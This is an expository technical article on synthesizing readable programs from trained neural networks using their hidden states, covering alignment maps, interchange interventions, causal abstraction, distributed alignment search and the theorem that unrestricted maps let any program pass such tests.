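# Using a neural network's hidden states, as well as its inputs and outputs, to synthesize a program that explains it

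## Programs, hidden states and the mapping between them

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program that meets a specification, which can be a logical formula, a description in English, a few examples, or the behaviour of a trained neural network. In the last case, researchers train a network on a task and then search for a short, readable program that does the same thing. A trained network is a long list of numbers, and nobody wrote down the procedure those numbers carry out. People can read a program and sometimes prove it correct, which is why Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, propose turning networks into code.

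Black-box synthesis uses only the network's inputs and outputs. White-box synthesis also requires the program's intermediate variables to correspond to the network's hidden states, the vectors of numbers (activations) that the network computes between input and output. This requirement is added because many programs give the same outputs, so a program can match the network's behaviour while computing it quite differently.

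### Programs that fit the same examples

A synthesizer usually works by search. The survey *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) describes searching a space of programs for one that is consistent with a set of constraints. In synthesis from examples, the constraints are input-output pairs. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (Kudasov, 2026) uses the pairs 2→4, 3→9 and 4→16, for which the expected answer is x·x. The program x·(x·1) also fits these pairs, as does x² + (x−2)(x−3)(x−4) if the language has subtraction.

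These two rivals pose different problems. The cubic agrees with x² on the three examples but gives 31 instead of 25 at x = 5, so the ambiguity is about unseen inputs. Gulwani and colleagues note that a single example, "John Smith" → "Smith, J.", may leave millions of consistent programs in FlashFill, the tool in Microsoft Excel that infers text transformations. More examples reduce this ambiguity, and they are easy to get when a network supplies them. If two candidate programs disagree on some input, one can run the network on that input and discard any that doesn't match its output. If there are few possible inputs, one can run the network on all of them.

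The programs x·x and x·(x·1) agree on every input, so no number of examples can distinguish them. Mergesort and quicksort are a less trivial case, since both return the same list for every input. Mergesort cuts a list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Quicksort picks one element, puts the smaller ones before it and the larger ones after it, and repeats the process on each part. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2010) places algorithms between programs and functions, because many programs can express the same algorithm and many algorithms can compute the same function. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (Sohail and Ali, 2025) gives a more extreme example. One program searches for whole numbers with 2ⁿ − 7 = x² and returns the largest x it finds, which is 181, while the other returns 181 without searching.

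Ordinary synthesizers typically keep one expression for each distinct behaviour on the example inputs and drop the rest, even if they compute their outputs differently. Kudasov's small arithmetic language has several thousand expressions up to depth 3 but only a few dozen distinct behaviours, so this technique would drop nearly all of them. That is sensible for someone who wants a working spreadsheet formula, but the dropped expressions may include the one that correctly describes how a network arrives at its answers.

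Two things complicate counting the programs that remain. First, no procedure can decide, for arbitrary programs, whether they compute the same function, so over an infinite set of inputs it may be impossible to tell which of the two ambiguities one is facing. Second, "computes differently" has no agreed meaning. Few people would call x·(x·1) a different algorithm from x·x. Yanofsky considers it subjective which programs are essentially the same, and *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) gives examples where a series of small modifications turns one algorithm into a quite different one, and it is hard to say where the difference arises. The count therefore depends on which differences the person counting cares about.

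Underdetermination means that several different programs fit all the evidence equally well. One remedy is richer evidence. Gulwani and colleagues point out that a trace, a step-by-step description of how the program should treat an input, contains more information than an input-output pair. For example, a trace of a sorting run would usually show whether the algorithm was mergesort or quicksort. Recorded hidden states are the closest thing a network has to a trace, but they are unlabelled vectors of real numbers.

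### Hidden states in three kinds of network

A feed-forward network, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant vector and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden state after a layer is the vector that layer outputs, with one entry for each neuron.

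A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state from step to step:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), yₜ = g(hₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ the hidden state and yₜ the output. The functions f and g are the same at every step, so anything the network retains about earlier inputs must be stored in h. In the networks of Michaud and colleagues, f and g are small MLPs.

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. These vectors form the residual stream, and every layer adds something to them. Attention heads move information between tokens. As Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) set out in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, a head projects the vectors into queries Q and keys K, each of length dₖ, and computes a matrix of weights

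A = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)

in which each row sums to one and fixes how much one token draws from each of the others. An MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, write these parts as operations in a small programming language: a head becomes an instruction to select positions and average over them, and an MLP becomes a function applied position by position.

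### Finite-state machines and symbolic regression

The recurrent equations resemble a finite-state machine, which is a program with finitely many states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. For example, a machine that adds two binary numbers from right to left receives one digit from each number at each step. If the output may depend only on the current state, as in yₜ = g(hₜ), the state has to hold both the digit just produced and the carry, so the machine needs four states. With four possible pairs of input digits, the table has sixteen rows.

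A table like that is already a program, but it doesn't explain much. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces a table of numbers. If the input digits are a and b and the old carry is c, it should find that the new digit is the remainder of a + b + c after division by 2, and that the new carry is 1 exactly when a + b + c is at least 2. These two formulas replace sixteen rows and make it obvious that the machine is adding.

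Converting a recurrent network into such a table requires discretisation, which replaces continuous hidden states with values from a finite or countable set, such as bits or integers. For example, a network trained to add might represent a carry of one sometimes as 0.98 and sometimes as 1.03, and discretisation has to treat both as the same state.

### The alignment map

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, say that an explanation of a network needs a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", its location in the network. The "where" comes from an alignment map, which is the rule that translates hidden states into values of a program's variables.

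In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define an alignment in two parts. The first assigns a separate group of neurons to each program variable and may leave some neurons unassigned. The second gives each group a function that maps its activations to the variable's values. Their example is a task with four shapes as input, where the right answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The obvious program computes a true-or-false variable for each pair and checks whether the two are equal. In a network they built by hand to carry out this program, four of the eight neurons in the first hidden layer align with the first pair's variable and the other four with the second pair's. The alignment leaves the remaining hidden neurons unassigned.

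Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore lets the map rotate the hidden state first, so that a variable can align with a direction spread over many neurons. Gradient descent can be used to search for a suitable rotation.

### What counts as correspondence

Researchers can require several things of a map between hidden states and program variables. The weakest requirement is that when the network and the program run on the same set of many inputs, the network's hidden states translate into the values of the program's variables. Even if they match, the network may not use the information. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection to probes, which are models that read information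 out of activations, because what a probe finds may play no causal role in the network's behaviour.

Another demand concerns transitions. Taking a step in the network and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then taking a step in the program. For a recurrent network with alignment map τ and a program with update rule F, this means

τ(f(h, x)) = F(τ(h), x)

Méloux and colleagues call a map with this property consistent. If the whole program state already matches at every step of the recorded runs, the equation adds a constraint only on hidden states that no recorded input produced. Given a discrete τ, one can also use the equation to obtain F directly from the network's transitions.

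The remaining demands involve changing the network. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces part of its hidden state with the value that part takes on another input, the source. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the program and compares the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these interventions after which the network's output matches the candidate program's.

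Geiger, Wu and colleagues work through a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, 1 for true and 0 for false, and has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. That happens only when both inputs are true, so it computes AND without error. The candidate program copies the inputs into two variables, V₁ and V₂, and returns V₁ AND V₂. The alignment pairs h₁ with V₁ and h₂ with V₂.

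Now suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and h₁ takes its value from the source. In the program, V₁ becomes true and V₂ was already true, so the prediction is "true". In the network, h₁ is now 0.45 and h₂ is still 0.5, so the sum is 0.95 and the answer is "false". Each of the two variables has sixteen ordered pairs of base and source, which makes 32 interventions. In six of them, the network's answer differs from the program's prediction, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. A single small training update to the weights raises it to 100% without changing the network's answers on the four ordinary inputs.

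The recorded states alone would not have revealed the mismatch. Over the four inputs, h₁ is at least 0.45 whenever V₁ is true and at most 0.05 whenever it is false, so a threshold on h₁ recovers V₁ perfectly, and the same is true of h₂ and V₂. The mismatch appears only in combinations such as (0.45, 0.5), which no input produces. Interventions therefore provide evidence that recordings lack, but they test the network in states it would never reach by itself. *Causal Abstraction* points out that if the base and the source are always the same input, the intervention changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary input-output accuracy.

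Finally, one can require that a program be able to replace a component. Hayes and colleagues write programs that produce an attention head's weight matrix from the text alone, substitute this matrix for the head's own, and measure how much worse the language model performs. They call this an interchange intervention too, although the inserted values come from a program rather than a second run of the network.

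All of these differ from match accuracy, the share of inputs on which an extracted program gives the same answer as the network. Huang and colleagues use a strict version, in which the program and the network must make the same prediction at every token position that counted in training. Even this version compares only outputs, so a program could score 100% and have nothing in common with the network's internal steps.

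### Two questions

More than one program can meet these demands. For the hand-built network that compares pairs of shapes, a different program could count how many of the two pairs match (0, 1 or 2) and answer "true" unless the count is 1. If the count is aligned with all eight neurons of the first hidden layer, swapping all eight gives the network the source's entire state at that layer. The network then returns the source's answer, as the counting program predicts. This program and the earlier one both reach an IIA of 100%. One might call the counting program a coarser description rather than a rival, but the IIA doesn't show whether that is right.

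This raises the questions of how many candidate programs the correspondence requirement excludes beyond those that inputs and outputs already exclude, and which assumptions about the alignment map are responsible. The map may have to treat neurons individually or be free to mix them, it may be a simple threshold or an arbitrarily complicated function, and it may assume that the hidden states are discrete. These choices affect which programs pass, and researchers make them before examining any hidden states.

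## What hidden states can rule out in theory

Suppose a synthesizer works from a finite list of candidate programs, such as every expression up to a certain length in a small language. Let V_IO be the set of candidates that give the network's output on every input. Let T be the class of alignment maps that the researcher allows, for example "a threshold on one neuron" or "any function at all". V_T then contains the members of V_IO for which some map in T translates the network's hidden states into the values of the program's variables, again on every input. The gain from looking inside the network is

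log₂(|V_IO| / |V_T|) bits

A gain of one bit means the hidden states halve the list, and a gain of zero means they remove nothing. Allowing more maps can only enlarge V_T, so it can only reduce the gain. If V_T is empty, the formula gives an infinite gain even though the method has failed, because either the list didn't contain the network's program or T was too narrow to find it.

If T contains every function, the hidden states rule out a program exactly when two inputs produce the same hidden state but give the program's variables different values. Otherwise, a map can assign each hidden state the value that the program's variables have on any input that produces it. If no two inputs share a hidden state, such a map always exists, because it can be a lookup table with one row per input. V_T then equals V_IO and the gain is zero, however many activations the researcher records. Under some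 further assumptions, interventions don't help either. Trained networks often give every input a different hidden state, since two inputs rarely produce exactly the same long vector of real numbers.

### A network for XOR

The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This network computes it with two hidden neurons, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

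h₁ = ReLU(x + y)
h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

Here are three programs that compute the same function:

- The cases program computes "x and not y" and "y and not x", and returns 1 if either is true.
- The OR/AND program computes "x or y" and "x and y", and returns 1 if the OR is true and the AND is false.
- The carry program counts the ones, sets a carry to 1 if both inputs are 1, and returns the count minus twice the carry.

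| Input (x, y) | Hidden state (h₁, h₂) | Output | Cases program's variables | OR, AND | Count, carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |

The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) share the hidden state (1, 0), but "x and not y" is false for the first and true for the second. No function can return both values for the same hidden state, so the hidden layer rules out the cases program under any T. This applies only to the hidden layer, because the input layer has a different vector for each input and a lookup table there would fit the cases program.

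The hidden states are consistent with both the OR/AND program and the carry program. The carry program's count and carry are h₁ and h₂ themselves, and thresholding each neuron at 0.5 gives the OR/AND program's variables. If the three candidates are the only ones, ruling out one of them gains log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits, of information.

Interchange interventions can separate the two survivors. Swapping h₁ or h₂ between inputs creates three combinations that no input produces:

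| Hidden state (h₁, h₂) | Network's output | Carry program | OR/AND program |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 0 |

If the researcher treats any output above 0.5 as 1 and everything else as 0, both programs agree with the network on all 32 possible swaps and have an IIA of 100%. If the outputs must match exactly, the carry program still scores 100%, but the OR/AND program fails on 12 swaps and scores 62.5%. So whether interventions separate the programs depends on how the researcher chooses to read the output. The researcher could also keep both programs and treat the OR/AND program as the coarser description, since OR is true exactly when the count is at least 1.

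Three hand-picked candidates say little about the size of the gain. A more systematic list contains every program that computes two true-or-false values A and B from the inputs and then combines them into an answer. There are 16 possible functions for each of the three steps, which makes 4,096 programs, and 168 of them compute XOR. (The carry program isn't on this list, because its count takes three values.)

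| Requirement | Programs left | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs match | 168 | 0 |
| A and B are any functions of the hidden state | 96 | 0.81 |
| A and B are thresholds on weighted sums of h₁ and h₂ | 96 | 0.81 |
| A and B are thresholds on separate neurons | 16 | 3.39 |
| Thresholds on separate neurons, and every interchange intervention succeeds (outputs cut at 0.5) | 8 | 4.39 |

All the rows that use recorded activations use the same ones. Most of the gain comes from requiring each variable to have its own neuron, and it disappears once the map can mix the two neurons. The three hidden states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) form a triangle, and a straight line can separate any corner of a triangle from the other two, so a threshold on a weighted sum can imitate every function of the hidden state. The same thing happens in larger networks when the number of distinct hidden states is at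 most one more than the number of neurons, unless the states lie in some special arrangement. Requiring the map to be linear can therefore rule out nothing when the layer is wide and the set of test inputs is small.

The 16 programs that pass with separate neurons are two procedures, each written in eight ways (by negating A or B, or exchanging them). One is "OR and not AND", and the other is "OR xor AND". They give different results only when AND is true and OR is false. No input produces that combination, but two of the 32 swaps do. The network then outputs −2, which counts as false, while "OR xor AND" gives true. The swaps therefore rule out "OR xor AND" and leave one procedure.

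### Cutting one search into several

Hidden states can also make a program easier to find, even if they rule out few other programs. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the answer is f(g(x₁) + … + g(x₁₀₀)), with f and g both unknown. Suppose a search must try a billion formulas to find each one. With only inputs and outputs, it has to test f and g together, which makes 10¹⁸ pairs. If the hidden states provide the values of g, it can search for g and f separately, which takes about 2 × 10⁹ trials. At a million trials per second, the first search would take about 32,000 years and the second about half an hour.

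No dataset contains the values of g, so Cranmer and colleagues took them from a graph network, a neural network whose architecture has the same shape. It computes a vector called a message for every pair of particles, adds up the messages each particle receives, and passes the sum to a second function that predicts the particle's acceleration. Similarly, in Newtonian mechanics, forces act between pairs of particles, and a particle's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. The researchers trained such networks on simulations of four or eight particles and then ran symbolic regression on the strongest component of the messages.

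Nothing in the training data mentions forces, so one may wonder why the messages should resemble them. Cranmer and colleagues sketch an argument. Leave the masses aside and suppose that the network predicts accelerations perfectly for any number of particles. Its second function φ must then turn one message into one force, and the sum of two messages into the sum of two forces:

φ(e₁ + e₂) = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂)

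This makes φ linear. If the message also has as many components as the force, and φ is invertible, each message is a linear transformation of the true force. For an inverse-square law in three dimensions, they recovered the formula (0.021Δx·m₂ − 0.077Δy·m₂)/r³, where Δx and Δy are the displacements, m₂ is the other particle's mass and r is the distance. This fits the description because it is a linear combination of the x and y components of the force.

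How often symbolic regression recovered the force law depended heavily on the number of message components. Cranmer and colleagues tried four ways of training on eight simulations, which covered four force laws in two and three dimensions. With 100 unrestricted components, symbolic regression never recovered the law. With two or three components, to match the dimension of the space, it succeeded all eight times. A penalty that pushed most of the 100 components towards zero gave six successes, and a different penalty gave four. The unrestricted networks predicted about as well as those with two or three components, so someone who saw only the outputs could hardly have guessed which network would yield a formula. On springs in two dimensions, for example, their errors were 0.047 and 0.046.

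The linearity argument suggests that the method failed on the unrestricted networks because a linear φ that turns 100 numbers into two must ignore at least 98 directions, and the messages can contain anything in those directions. A linear map from the whole message to the force should still exist, but a single component need not look like a force. The method therefore worked because the researchers restricted the network before training. They had to either know the right number of dimensions or use a penalty and hope that training would find it.

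A control experiment tested whether the regression had succeeded because of the intermediate values by giving the same software the raw data for all the particles at once. For a six-particle system, the software produced a formula that fitted badly and had no physical meaning.

Cranmer and colleagues, however, wanted laws of nature, and a good law may describe the network poorly. In another experiment, they trained a network on simulated clumps of dark matter and held out the 20% with the densest surroundings. On those, the network's average error was 0.142, while that of the formula extracted from it was 0.089. The formula's greater accuracy is excellent for a cosmologist, but it means that the formula doesn't match what the network computes on the held-out cases. They had also refitted the formula's constants to the data rather than to the network, which suited their purpose but made the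 formula less faithful to the network.

### Finite-state machines with visible states

The contrast between hidden and visible intermediate values is sharpest for finite-state machines. E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed in 1978 that finding the smallest machine consistent with given sets of accepted and rejected strings is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) recounts this and a stronger result from 1993 by Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth. If the smallest machine has m states, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a consistent machine with at most mᶜ states, whatever the constant c, unless P = NP.

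A 2020 proof by Zhang, which Dumitru and colleagues review, shows that the hard part is deciding which strings lead a machine to the same state. The proof turns graph colouring, where each point of a graph needs a colour different from those of the points connected to it, into a question about machines. Each point becomes a short string. For each pair of connected points, the proof adds an ending that the machine must accept after one string and reject after the other, so the two strings must lead to different states. A machine with K + 1 states fits the data exactly when K colours suffice for the graph.

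If the states are visible, that decision is already made. Each recorded step gives one row of the transition table, so filling in the table requires no search and takes time proportional to the length of the recording.

Dumitru and colleagues consider a single string of zeros and ones, where the observer learns after each symbol whether the machine accepts what it has read so far. Even with an output at every step, finding the smallest machine consistent with them all remains NP-complete. The observer still has to work out at which points the machine was in the same state.

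These hardness results overstate the advantage of hidden states in practice, because they concern the worst case for a fixed set of examples. A researcher who has the network can choose the inputs, and efficient algorithms exist for samples that are complete enough. The hidden states of a recurrent network also have to be discretised before they can be used. Aichernig, König and colleagues (2024), in *Learning minimal automata with recurrent neural networks*, avoided this problem by changing the network. They made the recurrent state a set of probabilities over k possible machine states and added a training penalty that pushed it towards a single state. This let them read off the machine's transition table, which isn't guaranteed to be possible with an ordinary network. They found the correct smallest machine in every case they tried, including models of real Bluetooth devices.

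Even the smallest machine may not be the one the network runs. Aichernig and colleagues describe a simple server with three states, two of which respond identically to every sequence of requests. Standard minimisation merges those two into one, leaving a two-state machine. Only a recording of the states could show which of the two machines is running.

### Synthesis from traces

Computer scientists worked on a similar problem long before large neural networks existed, at least since *Computer Program Synthesis From Computation Traces* (Biermann, 1973). *Constructing Programs from Example Computations* (Biermann and Krishnaswamy, 1976) describes a system in which a user works through example calculations on a display with a light pen. The system stores every step and then constructs the shortest program that would carry out the examples.

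Synthesizing a program from a trace still required a search, because a list of operations leaves out part of the state, the position in the program. A trace shows that the program added two numbers and later added two others, but not whether both additions came from the same line in a loop or from two separate lines. The preference for the shortest program decides between such possibilities. Biermann, Baum and Petry (1975), in *Speeding up the Synthesis of Programs from Traces*, warn that the search can take very long for nontrivial programs, and they reduce the work by preprocessing the trace, remembering failed attempts and combining several traces.

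The problem gets harder if the trace is missing some steps. *Program Synthesis From Partial Traces*, by Ferreira, Nicolet and colleagues, reconstructs scripts from logs that contain only the operations with outside effects, such as calls to a web service. It uses a scoring measure to avoid programs that are too general. A recording from one layer of a network is also a partial trace if the program has variables outside that layer.

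### Learning from intermediate steps

Learning theorists have recently calculated how much intermediate steps can help. They were motivated by chain of thought, the text that a language model writes before its answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies an unknown rule that reads a string and appends one symbol. The rule runs T times, and the last symbol is the answer. The learner sees either only the answers or all T symbols, and in both cases must predict the answers for new inputs.

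The number of examples the learner needs depends on the flexibility of the class of possible rules, measured by its VC dimension d. This is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. When the symbols are 0 or 1, Joshi and colleagues prove that the number of examples grows at most in proportion to d·T if the learner sees only answers, and to d·log T if it sees all T steps. They also construct classes for which a learner that sees only answers cannot avoid the factor T.

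Three papers from 2026 sharpened the result. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the dependence on T altogether when the steps are visible, although their bound contains another factor that can be exponential in d. Without the steps, they showed, almost any growth rate between constant and linear in T occurs for some class. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) then addressed whether a long trace costs more examples than a single step. It doesn't. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reach the best possible rate for binary symbols with a simple method, which trains several rules on random resamples of the data and lets them vote on each symbol. To get an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, it needs on the order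 of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples, whatever the length of the trace.

Results about computing time may matter more to someone studying a network, since they can generate as many examples from it as they like. Joshi and colleagues show that m traces of T steps are equivalent to m·T separate examples of a single step, so learning from traces is about as easy as learning one step. They apply this to a rule that compares a weighted sum of the last few bits with a threshold. Linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time when the steps are visible, but under a standard assumption related to cryptography, no polynomial-time method can learn to predict the answers when only the answers are visible. Cranmer and colleagues had the same advantage when they fitted f and g separately.

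*CoT Information* gives a way to measure how informative the steps are. In it, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) take two programs and ask how likely it is that, on a random input, they show the same steps and give the same answer. The negative logarithm of this probability is the information that separates them. I(ε) is the smallest such value between the true program and any program whose answers are wrong on more than a share ε of inputs. If H is a finite set of candidate programs, then

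(log|H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

examples are enough. Without the steps, the denominator would be ε. I(ε) is never smaller than ε, and it can be much larger, because two programs that rarely disagree about the answer may disagree about the steps all the time.

The paper tests this on finite-state machines, where the steps are the states that the machine visits. For random strings of ten symbols, the theory predicts that learning the machine perfectly takes about 600 times fewer examples if the states are visible. In simulations, it took between 100 and 1,000 times fewer. The reduction was smaller for a threshold rule that looks at the last eight bits and runs for 16 steps, with a predicted factor of about six and a measured factor of about five.

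These figures do not apply directly to white-box synthesis. One reason is that they concern errors on new inputs. I(ε) compares the true program only with programs that sometimes give wrong answers, so it leaves out any program that always gives the right answer but computes it differently. The cases program and the OR/AND program would both count as complete successes.

The bounds also assume that the true program is among the candidates. *CoT Information* describes how learning can fail when it isn't. If some candidate gets every answer right but no candidate ever reproduces the observed steps, all of them fit the steps equally badly. A learner that looks for the best match to steps and answers together then has no basis for preferring the candidate with the right answers, and would do better to ignore the steps. A researcher faces the same problem if their programming language can't express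 the network's method.

The most important difference is that the steps in these theories are already in the program's vocabulary, as symbols from the alphabet that the rule writes or names of the machine's states. On the input (1, 1), a learner who sees "count 2, carry 1" can discard the OR/AND program, because that program would have produced "OR 1, AND 1". But a researcher who sees the activations (2, 1) can't discard either program, because each one has an alignment map that explains them. The map is a second unknown, so if T is finite, the counting argument behind the bound has to cover every pair of a program and a map, and log|H| becomes log|H| + log|T|. If T contains every function and no two inputs share a hidden state, no number of recorded examples is enough.

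## Why an unrestricted mapping removes the constraint

When a lookup table can fit the recorded hidden states to any program, testing with interventions may not narrow the choice. Interventions put the network into states that no input produces, but the alignment map still determines what gets swapped. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every program for a task passes every interchange intervention on every network that solves the task.

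### Causal abstraction

The theorem concerns causal abstraction, the strict form of correspondence. A program P is a causal abstraction of a network N if intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention in the program:

τ(N(x; i)) = P(τ(x); ω(i))

Here N(x; i) is all the values in the network when it runs on input x under intervention i. τ translates these values into the program's variables, and ω(i) is the matching intervention in the program. In practice, researchers only test interchange interventions and compare the outputs, so they count an IIA of 100% as success.

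The theorem allows the map to transform a layer before assigning its dimensions to variables. The transformation need not be a rotation, but it must be invertible, because after a swap the researcher has to turn the numbers back into activations before the rest of the network can run.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* has a small example in which this matters. A network with two hidden neurons computes AND:

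h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The candidate program is again V₁ AND V₂, with each variable a copy of one input. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and the researcher aligns h₁ with V₁. After the swap, the program outputs "true", but the network has 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and outputs "false". The network's weights rotate the input by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the hidden state back before swapping, the two new dimensions equal x₁ and x₂, and the program passes every test.

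### Distributed alignment search

Few networks come with a known angle, so the same paper introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the map:

1. Choose a layer and divide its transformed dimensions into one block for each program variable, plus a leftover block.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, transform both hidden states, copy a variable's block from the source into the base, and transform the result back.
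3. Let the network finish, and compare its output with the program's output after the same swap. Adjust the map by gradient descent to reduce the difference, leaving the network's own weights alone.
4. Measure IIA on interventions that played no part in the training.

Méloux and colleagues call this order of work "what-then-where", since the researcher proposes the program before looking for it. In the basic method, the researcher sets the size of each block by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns the sizes too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the leftover block is meant for activity unrelated to the program's variables. DAS doesn't enforce this. It also doesn't require the researcher to specify which values in a block mean "true" and which mean "false", because the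 training depends only on the final output.

The choice in step 2 of what kind of transformation to allow amounts to a hypothesis about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues distinguish three:

- An identity map leaves the neurons as they are. It relies on the privileged bases hypothesis, according to which individual neurons are the natural units of storage.
- A linear map can mix neurons, usually by rotating the hidden state. It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which information lies along directions or in flat subspaces.
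- A non-linear map can also bend and fold the space. It relies on the non-linear representation hypothesis, according to which information may sit in regions of any shape.

A rotation of a 16-neuron layer has 120 adjustable numbers. The maps in the non-linear class were RevNets, neural networks whose layers can be undone exactly. Researchers can make a RevNet larger to represent more complicated maps.

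### The theorem

The theorem covers any program and any network that satisfy five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Every layer is injective, which means that different inputs always give different hidden states.
- Every layer is output-surjective, which means that for each possible answer, some hidden state at that layer makes the network give it.
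- The order of computation can match. The network needs enough layers and neurons to place each program variable after the ones it depends on, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The AND network above shows how the proof works. An alternative program could first compute V, which is true when x₁ = x₂, and then return "x₁ and V". This program computes AND correctly, but the network has no obvious equality test.

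No linear map makes this program pass. Take (1, 0) as the base. The program answers "true" if V comes from (0, 0) or from (1, 1), so each of those swaps has to push h₁ + h₂ above 1.8. Because the map and the hidden layer are both linear, a swap from (0, 1) changes the sum by the total of those two changes, which pushes it higher still. But V is false for (0, 1), so the program answers "false". (Giving V both dimensions doesn't help, because the network then just returns the source's answer.)

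An unrestricted map does make the rival program pass. If we number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, the map can give input n the code (n, n), where the first number belongs to V and the second is the leftover block. Either number alone identifies the input, so the first is enough to work out V. Swapping V from (0, 0) into (1, 0) combines the codes (1, 1) and (3, 3) into (1, 3), which no input produces. This code identifies both the source and the base, so it determines the program's answer, which is "true". The map still has to turn (1, 3) back into activations, and we can choose which. One choice is (0.7, 1.3), where the sum is 2.0 and the network answers "true". Of the twelve such mixed codes, the map sends three to hidden states where the network answers "true" and the other nine to states where it answers "false", so the rival program gets an IIA of 100%.

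The general proof works layer by layer. Countable inputs produce only countably many hidden states, so there are enough real numbers to give each state its own code. Injectivity lets each code identify its input. Swapping parts of codes between inputs creates mixed codes, and each must map to a hidden state that produces the program's answer. Output-surjectivity guarantees such a state for every answer the program might give. Because networks are continuous functions, infinitely many nearby states produce the same answer, so no two mixed codes have to share a state. When nothing is swapped, the map doesn't affect the output, so the network must solve the task by itself.

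In this construction, the map itself computes the answer the program would give after each swap, then selects activations that make the network produce that answer. The network only has to keep a record of its input and be able to produce each answer, and nearly any network can do both.

### When a layer discards information

The injectivity assumption fails when a layer discards information by giving different inputs the same hidden state. The hidden states can then exclude programs again, as they excluded the cases program for XOR. The more inputs a layer merges in this way, the more programs it excludes. A layer that kept only the final answer would exclude every program that needs any other information at that point.

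Networks seem to rarely merge different inputs into the same hidden state. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights is injective with probability one, ignoring rounding. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained MLP and found no two with the same hidden state. In the third layer, though, the nearest pairs that agreed on the task's two intermediate variables were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for pairs that didn't. For the raw inputs, the corresponding distances were 0.085 and 0.16. The network had brought inputs that agreed on these variables closer together without making their hidden states identical. If a researcher counted states 0.0003 apart as the same, some inputs would merge and the corresponding exclusions would return.

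The assumption about the order of computation also rules out some programs. Even with an unrestricted mapping, a program with five steps that depend on each other can't fit into a network with two hidden layers.

### Experiments

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps by gradient descent. Their main task was hierarchical equality, the problem of four shapes in two pairs, with each shape represented by four random numbers. The network was an MLP with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. They tested three programs:

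- "Both equality relations" computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.
- "Left equality relation" computes whether the first pair matches and leaves everything else to the last step.
- "Identity of first argument" copies the first shape and leaves everything else to the last step.

The second program is a less detailed version of the first, but the third is a competing explanation, because a network that has already compared the shapes no longer needs the first shape.

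The original DAS paper had tested the same programs with rotations. These are its best results for layers of 16 neurons and blocks of eight dimensions, where guessing gives about 0.50:

| Program | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left equality relation | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of first argument | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

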